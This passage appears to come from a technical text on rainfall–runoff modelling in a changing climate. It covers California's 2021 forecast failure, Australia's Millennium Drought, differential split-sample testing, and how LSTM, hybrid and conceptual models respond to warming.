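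Even so, representing soil moisture did not solve the whole problem. In early April, the federal forecasts gave a volume that each river had a 90% chance of exceeding. Most rivers ended below that volume, many by 10–20%. The centre considered this an expected result of dry soils and one of the driest springs on record. That is partly fair, since flows in such a dry spring should fall at the bottom of any reasonable range. But the federal ranges were too narrow, because they allowed only for uncertainty about future precipitation and not for errors in the model.

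### The consequences and the audit

Water supplies were severely affected, mostly by the drought rather than the forecast. In late May, the federal Bureau of Reclamation cut its allocation to cities and industry from 55% to 25% of historical use, and confirmed that most agricultural contractors would get nothing. According to its announcement, reproduced in Maven's Notebook's *THIS JUST IN … Reclamation updates Central Valley Project 2021 water supply* (2021), forecasts for four northern rivers had fallen by 685,000 acre-feet between 1 April and 1 May. This was the change in the forecast, not the final error. By early August, Lake Oroville was at its lowest level ever and its power plant could no longer generate electricity.

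A better forecast would have given managers more time to prepare for the shortage. The auditor found one direct loss, at the El Dorado Irrigation District. The district's licence tied the flow it had to leave in its streams to the state's median forecast, so the high forecast prevented it from storing an estimated 925 acre-feet, about a year's supply for 2,750 households. The error could easily have done more damage, because the forecasts also help decide whether a year is officially wet, dry or critical, which affects how much water the large state and federal projects must release. In 2021 even the inflated forecasts put the Sacramento Valley in the driest class, so the error did not change the rules that applied.

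The auditor's main criticism was that the department had foreseen the problem. In 2008 it had written that water managers could no longer rely solely on historical patterns. In 2010 it hired the US Geological Survey to develop new forecasting models for some watersheds, but it abandoned the project in 2019 because the models were taking too long and were impractical to run. It also had no formal process for checking its forecasts each year. Its stated goal was for actual runoff to fall within the 80% range, which is easy to meet if the range is wide. The February 2021 range for the San Joaquin Valley covered three official classes of year.

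The department attributed the error to climate change. It said that prolonged warmth and dryness had left a moisture deficit, so less of the snow became runoff, and that this showed the need to move away from statistical methods based on an outdated record. But it denied that it had been slow to act, and the manager of its forecasting unit said staff had worked tirelessly on the earlier models. He also objected to judging the forecasts by their medians alone. His objection is statistically reasonable, but less so in practice, because several legal requirements use the median.

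Both sides may have made the remedy sound more certain than it was. The auditor looked at four other agencies whose models included information such as temperature or soil moisture. Two could supply past forecasts, and both had overestimated the 2021 runoff. Over five years, the federal centre's forecasts from March onwards were more accurate on average than the state's, but the Turlock Irrigation District's were not consistently better. A single drought can't show that California's snow has permanently changed its relation to runoff, since wet years may refill the soil. The department's interim measure, fitting its equations to the last 30 years instead of 50, helps only with a gradual change. It leaves fewer years of data to fit and still doesn't include information about this year's soil.

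### What the California forecast assumes in 2026

The department has since added several tools. In *DWR Continues to Improve Forecasting as Spring Heats up in California*, the department's director, Nemeth (2026), lists a physical model of the snowpack in key watersheds, aircraft surveys of snow when funds allow, and a page that compares the state's runoff forecasts with those of other organisations. Nemeth also describes a tool that estimates soil moisture from the few sensors in the Sierra, but does not say whether the forecast equations use its estimates.

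The forecasts still rely on past weather for most of the season ahead. For its forecast of 1 March 2026, the California Department of Water Resources (2026) used measurements to the end of February, three days of observed weather in March and up to ten days of weather forecasts. After that it assumed "median climatology", meaning the middle value of past conditions, so its forecast of April–July runoff assumed median weather for all four months. A forecast made the same way on 1 April would use observed or forecast weather for at most 13 of the 122 days.

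This assumption is sensible if nobody can predict the weather months ahead, and most of California's precipitation has fallen by April anyway. But if springs are getting warmer, the median of past springs will be too cool. The department now also publishes weekly updates, which limit how long an error can last.

In the spring of 2026, California's weather strayed far from the median in both directions. PPIC's *A Whiplash Spring and California's Water Supply* (2026) describes record heat and very little precipitation in March, followed by a cool, rainy April that made up for only part of the lost snow. According to the California-Nevada River Forecast Center's *Water Resources Update* (2026), April precipitation was more than twice the average from the Feather River south to the Merced.

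### Australia's long drought

California's trouble developed over about two years. South-eastern Australia's Millennium Drought began in about 1997, lasted until floods in late 2010, and affected more than 500,000 square kilometres. In many places it was the longest drought in 100 to 150 years of records.

When rainfall decreases, runoff normally decreases by a larger percentage. In the invented catchment at the start of this section, cutting the rain by 20%, from 1,000 to 800 mm, cuts the runoff by 36%. A large fall in runoff therefore does not prove that the relation between rainfall and runoff has changed. Testing for a change requires comparing the runoff with that of earlier years that were equally dry. *Explaining changes in rainfall–runoff relationships during and after Australia's Millennium Drought* (Fowler, Peel and colleagues, 2022) summarises two studies that did this.

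Saft and colleagues (2015) compared the relation between yearly rainfall and runoff before and during the drought. In about half of the catchments they studied, a given amount of rain produced significantly less runoff during the drought. These shifts were most common in drier, flatter catchments with little forest. The exact proportion depends on the statistical test, because a given loss may not be significant in a river whose flow varies widely from year to year.

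Peterson and colleagues (2021) then looked at what happened in Victoria's catchments after the rain returned. By 2017, more than half of the shifted catchments had not recovered, despite wet years in 2010, 2011 and 2016. A year of average rainfall still produced less runoff than it had before 1997. Changes in the seasonal pattern of rainfall, in land cover or in how flow was measured did not explain this.

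These results also explain why conceptual models overestimated the flow. A model calibrated on the years before 1997 reproduces the old relation between rain and runoff, so it predicts too much runoff once the catchment produces less from the same rain. Coron and colleagues and Fowler and colleagues found this kind of error when they tested models in many Australian catchments. The water balance does not prevent it, because a model can account for all the water and still assign too much of it to the river.

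### Competing explanations for the lost runoff

Fowler and colleagues assessed 24 possible explanations against when and where the losses occurred. They judged three plausible and ten inconsistent with the evidence, and had reservations about the other eleven, some of which may apply only in certain catchments. They concluded that the main climatic cause was the unprecedented length of the drought, combined with changes in groundwater. Groundwater storage fell, the layer of unsaturated ground above it thickened, and rivers became less connected to groundwater. Higher evaporative demand and small private dams, which capture runoff before it reaches the rivers, also contributed.

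The drought's length complicates the diagnosis. This was a relation shift when judged by yearly rainfall, because earlier dry years had produced more runoff. But the records contained no drought that long, so it was also an input shift when judged by rainfall over a decade.

A simple calculation shows how a long drought could have this effect. In a single dry year, a catchment might receive 600 mm of rain and lose 550 mm to evaporation. If its groundwater, filled in wetter years, supplies another 40 mm, the river carries 90 mm. After seven more such years, the groundwater may supply only 5 mm, so the river carries 55 mm with the same rain and evaporation.

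It is harder to explain why rivers stayed low after the drought. If groundwater was absorbing some of the rain as it refilled, runoff would return to normal once it was full. But Peterson and colleagues found that the catchments appeared to have settled into a new state rather than to be recovering slowly. They thought the most likely reason was that a larger share of the rain was evaporating, including through plants. In that case runoff could stay low indefinitely. These explanations are hard to distinguish using only records of rain and flow, because either could remove the same 40 mm from the river. Measurements of groundwater and evaporation would help, but few catchments have long records of both. Fowler and colleagues say that a convincing physical explanation is still lacking.

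### Models without a long memory

In 2020, Fowler and several of the same colleagues argued that many commonly used runoff models lack long, slow dynamics. HBV's stores, for example, fill and empty over months. If they return to about the same level each year, the model simulates the eighth year of a drought almost like the first and cannot build up the long deficit that the calculation above requires.

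The argument fits the Australian evidence well, because both the length of the drought and the fall in groundwater suggest a slow store that the models lacked. But adding one may not fix them. A store that simply drains and refills would lead a model to predict a slow recovery, which is not what Peterson and colleagues found, and it would not account for water captured by private dams. A calibration record without a long drought also does little to constrain the size or speed of the extra store, so many different values would fit the record equally well but give different predictions for the next drought.

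California used a statistical equation, and the Australian cases involved conceptual models, so distrusting neural networks is not enough to avoid the problem. A familiar method or a correct water balance offers only limited protection. But these cases do not show that a neural network would have done better.

An LSTM would have faced some of the same difficulties. On 1 April 2021, the 365-day input of Kratzert and colleagues' network would have included California's dry summer and autumn of 2020, and so some of the information that the state's equation lacked. The network would still have needed similar years in its training data to learn how such conditions affect snowmelt. In the eighth year of the Australian drought, the same network would have received no weather data from most of the previous seven years. A longer input might help, but only if the training data included catchments that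 had already experienced a similar drought.

### How each shift could have been noticed

In California, the signs were available before the April forecast. The California-Nevada River Forecast Center's *WY2021 Water Resources Update* (2021), dated 11 March, warned that some of the snowmelt would go into extremely dry soil and that runoff could fall outside the range of the centre's forecasts. In *Hydrology and Project Operations Update*, White and White (2021) told state regulators in April that October-to-March runoff in the Sacramento Valley was the third lowest since 1906. The snowpack may have looked ordinary for a dry year, but such low runoff alongside it was unusual.

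State forecasters noticed something was wrong. Emails obtained by the auditor show that in March they asked the federal centre why its forecasts were so much lower than theirs. The centre's staff replied that soil moisture was probably the reason. The state's staff then tried to adjust their own model but struggled, probably because it had no direct way to use soil moisture information. They could still have used their judgement to widen the published range or lower the median. They had another warning in early April, when the snow was melting but the rivers were not responding. The department cut its forecasts by more than a quarter in May.

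The Australian shift was harder to see at first, because a single low flow is not unusual in a dry year. It would have shown up in the model's errors over several years. If a model is as likely to be too high as too low, and each year's error is independent, it will be too high five years in a row only about 3% of the time. Such a run would have been a good reason to investigate by 2002, but not proof, because errors often persist from one year to the next, and among 100 catchments about three would show the same run by chance. Falling groundwater levels in the same catchments would have made the case much stronger and suggested what the model was missing.

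## Testing a model on a climate unlike the one it was fitted to

Forecasters in California and modellers in Australia discovered their models' errors from observed river flows, when people were already relying on the estimates. A hydrologist can look for such errors sooner by testing a model across contrasting periods in the past record, for instance by fitting it on wet years and scoring it on dry ones. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, made this one of four tests. The scheme matches the difficulty of the test to the difficulty of the model's intended task, and Klemeš did not claim it as a new technique.

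### Four tests for four jobs

A river's flow is harder to estimate if nobody has measured it, and harder again if the climate or land cover will differ from anything on record. These two difficulties, separately and together, give four kinds of job:

| Job | Test | Fit the model on | Score it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauged river, similar climate | Split-sample | Part of the river's record | Another part |
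| Ungauged river, similar climate | Proxy-basin | A gauged neighbour | A second gauged neighbour |
| Gauged river, changed climate | Differential split-sample | Wet years, for example | Dry years |
| Ungauged river, changed climate | Proxy-basin differential split-sample | Wet years of one neighbour | Dry years of another |

Passing an easier test does not show that a model will work under harder conditions. The straight line fitted to the invented catchment in the previous section would easily pass a split-sample test, yet its prediction for the very dry year was 39% too low.

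Suppose a planner expects a drier climate and has 40 years of flow records from the river. To test the model on a shift in the same direction, the planner fits it to 15 of the 20 wettest years and holds out the other five wet years and all 20 dry ones. Snow and groundwater carry over from one year to the next, so the model has to run through the whole record in order, even though each score uses only some of the years. If NSE is 0.80 on the fitting years, 0.75 on the five held-out wet years and 0.60 on the dry years, then roughly 0.05 of the loss comes from moving to unfamiliar years and another 0.15 from the drier climate. Without the five held-out wet years, the planner would attribute the whole 0.20 to the climate.

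Klemeš described the power of these tests as "rather modest" and considered even complete success necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model. The tests measure only how well simulated flow matches observed flow, and a faulty model can match it well when the test climate differs only mildly from the calibration climate. In an earlier example, gauges that missed some snow led a calibrated model to put yearly evaporation at 300 mm instead of 400 mm, although its runoff of 600 mm was correct. If evaporation is 5% higher in the warm years on record, true runoff falls to 580 mm and the model gives 585 mm. An error of less than 1% would pass almost any test, but the model underestimates the change in runoff by a quarter and will continue to do so as the warming grows.

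### Conceptual models in wetter and drier years

*Technical Note – RAT* (Nicolle, Andréassian and colleagues, 2021) reports that hydrologists made little use of the differential test before the 2010s. In an early application, Refsgaard and Knudsen applied Klemeš's scheme to three models on three catchments in Zimbabwe (*Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models*, 1996). Nicolle and colleagues report that the differential test's results were not very different from the ordinary test's.

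Australian records provided stronger contrasts. Vaze and colleagues (2010) calibrated four common models on 61 catchments in the south-east, using the wettest and the driest 10, 20, 30 and 40 years of each record, and then simulated the remaining years. According to the summary by Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2011) in *Pathologies of hydrological models used in changing climatic conditions*, the models lost accuracy and gained bias as the difference in yearly rainfall between the calibration and simulation periods grew. Models calibrated on average or wet years had more trouble simulating dry years than the reverse, which is a problem for drought planning.

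One possible reason is that some processes affect the river only in certain climates. Coron and colleagues give the example of groundwater moving between catchments, which may visibly reduce flow only in a long drought. A wet calibration period, however long, then contains almost no information about the parameter that controls this exchange. Calibrated parameter values can also depend on the climate of the fitting years. Merz and colleagues calibrated HBV on successive five-year periods in 273 Austrian catchments, and the snow and soil moisture parameters changed with air temperature and potential evaporation, even though they are supposed to describe the catchment and so should not change with the weather.

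Other studies did not fit this pattern. In a Korean catchment, the parameters that failed under other conditions were mainly those fitted to dry periods. In a study of 17 African catchments, about two-thirds had stable parameters despite large falls in rainfall and runoff, and the parameter changes in the rest had no obvious link to climate. Coron and colleagues concluded in 2011 that hydrologists had reached no consensus but could not simply carry parameters from one climate to another.

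The result of a single test also depends on where the modeller divides the record. In 2012 Coron and others therefore published a test on 216 Australian catchments that used every possible division. They cut each record into periods of equal length, calibrated the model on each period in turn and scored it on the others, so that some pairs had similar climates and others very different ones. A 47-year record, for example, contains 38 overlapping ten-year periods, which form 812 ordered pairs with no year in common. With so many pairs, a modeller can plot the error against the change in rainfall and see whether the error grows steadily. Models calibrated in wetter periods tended to overestimate flow in drier ones, as they did in the Millennium Drought.

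Calibrating 38 times is easy with a small conceptual model but takes a lot of computation with a large one. Nicolle and colleagues proposed a shortcut that needs only one simulation of at least 20 years. The modeller calculates the percentage error in total flow for each year, then checks whether it rises or falls with that year's temperature, precipitation, or ratio of precipitation to potential evaporation. For example, if the error rises by 4 percentage points per degree, the model may overestimate flow by 12% in a climate 3 °C warmer, assuming the relation stays linear. On 21 French catchments, the shortcut gave slopes very similar to those from the full set of paired periods.

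The shortcut reuses the calibration years, and Nicolle and colleagues reason that each year has little influence among so many. That is plausible for the four-parameter model they used, but a neural network can fit individual years much more closely, so its errors should be measured on years left out of training. Nicolle and colleagues also tested three climate variables in each of 21 catchments at the 5% level, so about three of the 63 results would appear significant by chance.

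### Failures caused by calibration

A failed test does not necessarily mean that the model's structure is wrong. The differential test tries only the parameter values that scored best in the fitting years, and because of equifinality many other values may have scored almost as well. Take three invented parameter sets for one model:

| Parameter set | NSE in wet years | NSE in dry years |
|---|---|---|
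| 1 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Calibration on the wet years selects parameter set 1, which then fails in the dry years. With set 2, the same equations work in both climates and score only 0.02 lower in the wet years than with set 1.

Fowler and colleagues looked for such cases in 2016, using five conceptual models on 86 Australian catchments. For each of the 430 combinations of model and catchment, they searched for parameter sets on the Pareto front, where a set's score in one climate can't be improved without lowering its score in the other. All three sets in the table are on this front. They compared the front with the result of the ordinary differential test and found that a model could fail the test even when its structure was capable of simulating both climates. In later work, quoted by Nicolle and colleagues, they warned that it is hard to tell which failures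 come from the structure.

This result is more useful to model designers than to users, because finding set 2 required flow data from the dry years, which a planner preparing for an unprecedented drought doesn't have. The result suggests that calibrating on overall fit alone may discard good parameter values, and that a modeller should try other ways of calibrating before rebuilding the model. It is also compatible with the later argument that many models lack a slow groundwater store, since a model without one may have no parameter set that works both before and during a long drought.

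Testing also requires holding back data that could have improved the fit. Shen, Tolson and Mai (2022), in *Time to Update the Split-Sample Approach in Hydrological Model Calibration*, compared 50 ways of dividing the record, using two conceptual models in 463 American catchments. According to an editors' highlight in Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, the results mean that modellers should calibrate on all their data and abandon the split. For a changed climate, a sensible compromise is to run the differential test first, to estimate the possible errors, and then refit the model on the full record before using it. The refitted model will have no test score of its own, but it will have been fitted to the widest available range of conditions.

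### Choosing a score and a benchmark

A test also needs a standard for passing. Seibert (2001), in *On the need for benchmarks in hydrological modelling*, pointed out that hydrologists often report "acceptable accuracy" without clearly defining the term. A benchmark defines it by requiring a model to do better than some simple alternative.

NSE uses the mean observed flow as its benchmark, which is an odd choice for a changing climate. In a test on warm years, that mean is calculated from the same warm years, so nobody could have known it in advance. The benchmark therefore already includes the average change in flow, but it ignores the seasons. Gelfan and Millionshchikova (2018) replaced it with benchmarks that include a trend when they tested a physically based model of the Selenga River for climate studies.

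NSE can also fall when the model's errors have not grown, because it measures them against the variance of the observed flow. If the mean squared error is 2 and the variance is 10, NSE is 0.80. If warming then shrinks the spring snowmelt peak and the variance drops to 8, the same error gives an NSE of 0.75. Comparing two models on the same years avoids this problem because both are measured against the same variance.

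For climate projections, an obvious benchmark is the assumption that flow will not change. A model that predicts the observed change no better than that assumption is of little use to a planner, even if its NSE is high.

### Neural networks in a warmer central Europe

The first comparisons that included neural networks were not encouraging. Bai and colleagues (2021) found that LSTMs lost more accuracy than two conceptual models when the test years were drier or wetter than the training years. Bohl and colleagues, whose cold-year scores appeared earlier, ran a much larger test in a warming climate, using 918 catchments in southern Germany, Austria, Switzerland and eastern France. They left out rivers with large reservoirs so that changes in flow would mostly reflect the weather.

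Besides the main test period of 2000–2023, they scored each model on the five warmest years in each catchment, which were typically 2.0 °C warmer than the training years. Precipitation and potential evaporation changed little, so this tests the models on warming but not on drought.

Bohl and colleagues used the hardest of Klemeš's four tests, in which both the climate and the catchment change. They divided the catchments into five groups and simulated each group with networks trained only on the other four. They tested their hybrid, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of HBV, in the same way. For HBV on its own, they simulated each catchment with parameters from the ten most similar catchments and averaged the ten simulations. For comparison, they also calibrated HBV on each river's own record, an advantage the other models did not have.

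| Median score | NSE, 1960–1990 | NSE, 2000–2023 | NSE, five warmest years | KGE, 1960–1990 | KGE, 2000–2023 | KGE, five warmest years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Hybrid | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| HBV, borrowed parameters | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| HBV, own record | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

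The LSTM has the highest NSE in every period. Its KGE is also higher than the hybrid's at first, but the difference is no longer statistically significant in 2000–2023. Both models perform far better than HBV with borrowed parameters. In the warmer periods they also match or slightly exceed HBV calibrated on the river itself, although they had no flow data from that river, which matters to anyone who needs estimates for an ungauged valley.

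The models rank differently when compared by how much accuracy they lost. Bohl and colleagues calculated the change in KGE in each catchment between 1960–1990 and 2000–2023. The median loss was 0.05 for the LSTM and 0.02 for both the hybrid and HBV with borrowed parameters. Most of the LSTM's loss came from errors in the volume and variability of its flows, and very little from their timing. It underestimated mean flow by 1% in the cold period and 6% in the warm one, while its correlation with observed flow fell only from 0.92 to 0.91.

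A smaller variance in the observed flows can't easily explain why the LSTM lost more NSE than HBV, because it lowers NSE most for the model with the largest errors, which was HBV. Part of the loss may have come from testing on years that were absent from the training data. When Bohl and colleagues scored a catchment on 1960–1990, the networks' training data included neighbouring catchments' records from the same years, which covered many of the same storms. There was no such overlap for 2000–2023. Withholding a few cold years from training in every catchment, like the five wet years in the planner's test, would have shown how much of the loss came from warming.

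HBV calibrated on each river's own record has the same problem. Its KGE fell by 0.05, as much as the LSTM's, but its score for 1960–1990 comes from the data used to fit it, so some decline was likely even without warming. The result still weakens any claim that a conceptual model is safe in a new climate just because it has explicit water stores.

The hybrid had an advantage in this test because Bohl and colleagues ran it separately for the two periods, so the network could produce a new set of HBV parameters from the weather of 2000–2023. The comparison is still fair, since the network used no flow data from those years. But the hybrid's small loss is not evidence that one fixed set of parameters works in both climates.

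### Simulated and observed changes in flow

Many climate studies report a percentage change in flow, so Bohl and colleagues also compared the simulated changes with the observed ones. Typical changes in mean flow relative to 1960–1990 were:

| | 2000–2023 | Five warmest years |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | −4.6% | −9.4% |
| LSTM | −8.5% | −12.6% |
| Hybrid | −7.6% | −10.1% |
| HBV, borrowed parameters | −5.0% | −7.4% |

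All three models got the direction of change right, but the LSTM overestimated the decline in both periods. For 2000–2023, its typical change differed from the observed one by 3.9 percentage points. Assuming no change gives a difference of 4.6 points, so the LSTM, the most accurate model in the study, was only slightly better on this measure. In the five warmest years, when the observed decline was larger, the LSTM was clearly better than assuming no change. These are typical values for the region, and the comparison could differ in individual catchments.

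HBV came closest to the observed change for 2000–2023, although it had the lowest NSE. A model can make large daily errors and still respond to warming by about the right amount, because subtracting one period from the other cancels the errors they share. The study's abstract describes the hybrid as agreeing well with the observed changes. This is true for the five warmest years, but the hybrid was nearly as far off as the LSTM for mean flow in 2000–2023.

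The LSTM also overstated the decline in high flows. The observed 99th percentile of daily flow fell by 3.6% in 2000–2023 and by 9.7% in the warmest years, whereas the LSTM simulated falls of 7.0% and 13.4%. The hybrid and HBV were closer to the observations. For low flows, the LSTM was the closest in the warmest years, so it does not exaggerate the effect of warming at every flow level.

### Snow catchments, where all three models lose accuracy

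In catchments where more than 30% of precipitation fell as snow, the losses in KGE did not differ significantly between the three models, although one might expect a model with an explicit snow store to cope best when warming changes the snow. The LSTM remained the most accurate throughout. Its median NSE fell from 0.82 in the cold period to 0.73 in the five warmest years, while the hybrid's fell from 0.73 to 0.66 and that of HBV with borrowed parameters fell from 0.60 to 0.47. The hybrid's advantage in keeping its accuracy therefore came from the catchments where rain dominates.

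HBV and the hybrid both simulated too little snow in Swiss and Austrian catchments. Compared with gridded snow estimates, which are themselves partly modelled, HBV's average snowpack was 22% too small in the cold period and 37% too small in the warmest years. The hybrid's was 24% and 33% too small in the same periods. Both models then produced too little flow from April to July. In 2000–2023, HBV underestimated mean annual flow in snow catchments by 24%, the hybrid by 14% and the LSTM by 7%.

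Bohl and colleagues suggest that the gauges missed some of the snowfall, that the models' simple melt rule was inadequate, or both. An LSTM can learn to compensate for missing snow, but HBV can only use the precipitation it is given. Hydrologists calibrating HBV for a single site often add a factor that increases recorded snowfall, but Bohl and colleagues left it out because it is hard to transfer between catchments. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to HBV as practitioners use it.

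### Three meanings of generalising well

Bohl and colleagues say that a model generalises well if its accuracy changes little between climates. Sacha Ruzzante, who later led the study of strongly seasonal rivers described earlier, questioned this in a published comment on the 2025 preprint of *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*. The term could mean the highest accuracy in the warm period, the smallest loss of accuracy, or the most accurate simulation of the change in flow. Ruzzante gave an example with peak flows in cubic metres per second:

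| | Cold period | Warm period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Model A | 90 | 135 | +50% |
| Model B | 90 | 148 | +64% |

Model B is more accurate than Model A in the warm period, and more accurate than it was in the cold period, so it is better by the first two meanings. But Model A is better for a study that reports percentage changes, because its estimates are always 10% too low and the percentage change between them is therefore exactly right.

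Raul Wood replied for the authors in February 2026 that they would also choose Model A. They thought a model should start out accurate and stay about equally accurate, and that a sudden improvement is suspicious because it suggests the errors depend on temperature. They did not accept the third meaning on its own, since a model can get the change right for the wrong reasons. However, they agreed to compare simulated and observed changes, and this exchange led to the comparison in the previous tables.

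The reply deals with Ruzzante's example but gives stability too much weight. HBV with borrowed parameters lost very little accuracy partly because its accuracy was already low, and a consistently poor model is no use to a reservoir operator. The operator needs accurate flow predictions for the coming, slightly warmer decade and, judging by NSE, should choose the LSTM. A planner who wants the percentage change in flow by mid-century has more reason to choose the hybrid or HBV, at least where rain dominates. A small loss of accuracy is useful mainly as a sign that a model might tolerate further warming, and doesn't show whether the model was good to begin with.

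The differences between the hybrid and the LSTM are also small. An anonymous referee asked whether they might fall within the models' uncertainty, and the authors acknowledged that the differences were not large. With 918 catchments, even a slight difference can be statistically significant if it appears in most of them, and neighbouring catchments are not fully independent evidence.

### The limit of past contrasts

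A differential test can only use climates that have already occurred. Nicolle and colleagues note that past variation may be far smaller than the changes hydrologists expect, so they too treat passing only as a prerequisite. The five warmest years in central Europe were 2.0 °C warmer than the training climate, whereas some studies of how LSTMs respond to warming have added 4 °C. Those five years also came from a period with fairly stable average precipitation, so they provide little evidence about a hotter, drier future.

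Extrapolating the results linearly would not be safe either. The LSTM's lead over the hybrid in median NSE was 0.08 in the training climate, 0.04 at 1.4 °C of warming and 0.06 at 2.0 °C, so these values don't show which model would be ahead at 4 °C.

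## Testing how a model responds when one input is changed

In a perturbation test, a hydrologist changes one input to a model, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the simulated flow moves in the right direction and by a plausible amount. This helps check whether a prediction makes physical sense when no past record can confirm or refute it, as with a prediction for an Alpine river in a climate 4 °C warmer.

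### What held-out years leave open

Weather records are limited in range, and the variables in them also tend to move together. Suppose that in a catchment, each year that is 1 °C warmer than average also receives 3 watts per square metre more sunlight. Model A predicts 25 mm more evaporation per degree and ignores sunlight. Model B predicts 10 mm more per degree, plus 5 mm for each extra watt per square metre. In years like those on record, both models predict 25 mm more evaporation per degree, so they score the same on any held-out years from that record. If the climate then warms by 4 °C without more sunlight, Model A predicts a 100 mm drop in river flow and Model B predicts a 40 mm drop.

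More years of data from similar conditions would not show which model is right. A perturbation test at least shows that the two models differ, because the tester can raise the temperature without changing the sunlight.

The tester runs the model on ordinary weather (the control run), repeats the run with one input changed, and subtracts the control result from the new one. The expected response comes from physical reasoning, so the test needs no flow measurements. If the change is an extra 60 mm storm, the river should carry between 0 and 60 mm more water in total, because it can't gain more than fell. If the air is warmer and precipitation stays the same, evaporation should normally rise and yearly runoff should fall, except where melting glaciers add water. The direction of a response is usually easier to justify than its size, and many wrong models will pass a test that sets wide limits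 on the size.

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing and use it for programs whose correct output nobody knows. *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models* (Reichert, Ma and colleagues, 2024) applied it to river models for the same reason.

### More runoff from warmer air in California

The best-known warming tests of neural networks are two experiments by Sungwook Wi and Scott Steinschneider of Cornell University. *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections* (2024) built on a simpler experiment published in 2022. For the earlier one, they trained an LSTM on 15 catchments that drain into California's Central Valley, then raised every day's temperature by 1, 2, 3 and 4 °C and left precipitation unchanged. They expected more runoff in winter and less in summer, because less snow would build up and it would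 melt sooner. They also expected less annual runoff, because more water would evaporate.

The LSTM got the seasonal change right and was the most accurate model on held-out years. Its average NSE was 0.86, compared with 0.79 for the Sacramento model, the best of the three process-based models. But in 6 of the 15 catchments, the LSTM predicted that total runoff would increase with warming, while none of the process-based models predicted an increase in any catchment. On the Feather River, for example, the process-based models predicted a loss of 16 to 26 mm of yearly runoff per degree of warming, and the LSTM predicted a small gain.

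A differential test did not reveal this problem. When Wi and Steinschneider retrained the LSTM on the 15 coldest years and tested it on the ten warmest, its NSE still averaged 0.79.

Wi and Steinschneider thought the LSTM's predicted increase in runoff was very unlikely, because several studies of measured flows link warming to less runoff from the same precipitation. Earlier melt could in principle leave more water for the river by moving it into months when little evaporates. Wi and Steinschneider also ran the test on an LSTM that Kratzert and others had trained on 531 catchments across the United States. Its predicted runoff increased with warming in only 27 of them, about 5%. Some of the 27 have glaciers, so the increase may be realistic there for a while. Others are in southern California and Arizona, where there is little or no snow, so earlier melt can't explain the increase.

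Adding a process-based model's evaporation estimates to the Californian LSTM's inputs had mixed results. The Sacramento model's estimates eliminated all the increases in runoff, but estimates from either of the other two models led to more increases than before. All three versions were at least as accurate on held-out years as the original LSTM, so the usual scores gave no reason to prefer the Sacramento version.

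*Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models* reports a similar contrast on a larger scale. LSTMs predict flow accurately in the 672 North American catchments it covers, but in more than 70% of the rain-dominated ones, a short rise in temperature increased the simulated flow, even without rain.

The training data can also change the result. Reichert and colleagues compared conceptual and machine learning models fitted to American catchments. The machine learning models were more accurate in both calibration and validation periods, but the size and sometimes the sign of a response depended on the training data. Models that passed the same tests could still predict different amounts of change. A pass therefore applies to one trained network, and anyone who retrains it on new data has to repeat the test.

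### Why temperature stands in for energy

The direction of the response to warming is fairly clear, but its size depends on potential evapotranspiration (PET), which hydrologists calculate in different ways. Evaporating water takes energy, most of which comes from sunlight. Some formulas include that energy, while others estimate PET from temperature because temperature is easier to measure.

Wi and Steinschneider used one formula of each kind. The Hamon formula depends on temperature and the length of the day:

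PET = 1.2 × 29.8 × D × e(T) / (T + 273.2)

Here D is the number of daylight hours, T is the temperature in °C, and e(T) is the pressure of water vapour in saturated air, in kilopascals. The Priestley–Taylor formula starts from the available energy:

PET = 1.1 × [Δ / (Δ + γ)] × R / λ

R is net radiation, the radiation the ground absorbs minus what it gives off, and λ is the energy needed to evaporate a given amount of water. Temperature enters mainly through Δ, which is how much e(T) rises per degree. γ is nearly constant at about 0.066 kilopascals per degree.

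Suppose a 15 °C day warms to 19 °C while radiation stays the same. In the Hamon formula, e(T) rises from 1.71 to 2.20 kilopascals, and PET increases by 27%. In Priestley–Taylor, the fraction in square brackets rises from 0.625 to 0.675, and PET increases by only 8%. In practice, net radiation also grows slightly because warming changes the heat radiation exchanged between ground and air, but Wi and Steinschneider put this effect at generally less than 5%.

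The choice of formula has a large effect on predicted river flow. Suppose a catchment receives 1,000 mm of precipitation a year, half of it evaporates and half reaches the river, and evaporation rises in proportion to PET. The predicted annual flow then falls by 135 mm (27%) with the Hamon formula and by 40 mm (8%) with the Priestley–Taylor formula.

Past records don't show which figure is right. Hot days have usually been sunny, so the two formulas give similar PET for the past climate, and models trained with either one scored about equally well. Several earlier studies found that temperature-based formulas overestimate the increase in PET under warming, so Wi and Steinschneider treated the smaller loss as the more realistic one. The Priestley–Taylor formula is itself partly empirical, so its estimate is better but not exact.

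A neural network can learn the same shortcut that the Hamon formula uses. Wi and Steinschneider compared pairs of American catchments with nearly equal precipitation. When one catchment was 4 °C warmer, it had on average about 20% less flow and about 20% more PET, but it also received about 9% more sunlight. When they raised each catchment's temperature by 4 °C in the Priestley–Taylor formula and kept sunlight the same, PET rose by a median of only 11.5%. A network that learns about warming by comparing cool and warm catchments may therefore attribute to temperature some of the drying that extra sunlight caused.

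### The Great Lakes experiment

In their 2024 study, Wi and Steinschneider used 212 catchments around the Great Lakes and the Ottawa River, 141 for training and 71 for testing. They compared three process-based models (HBV, Sacramento and the simpler HYMOD) with three learned ones: an ordinary LSTM, a version that conserves water mass, and a further version that also returns any water loss above PET to the river. They trained every model twice, once with each PET formula. Then they raised all temperatures by 4 °C, recalculated PET, and left the other weather inputs unchanged.

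All three learned models had median KGEs above 0.71 on the test catchments. The process-based models reached only 0.54 to 0.58 with parameters taken from a nearby catchment.

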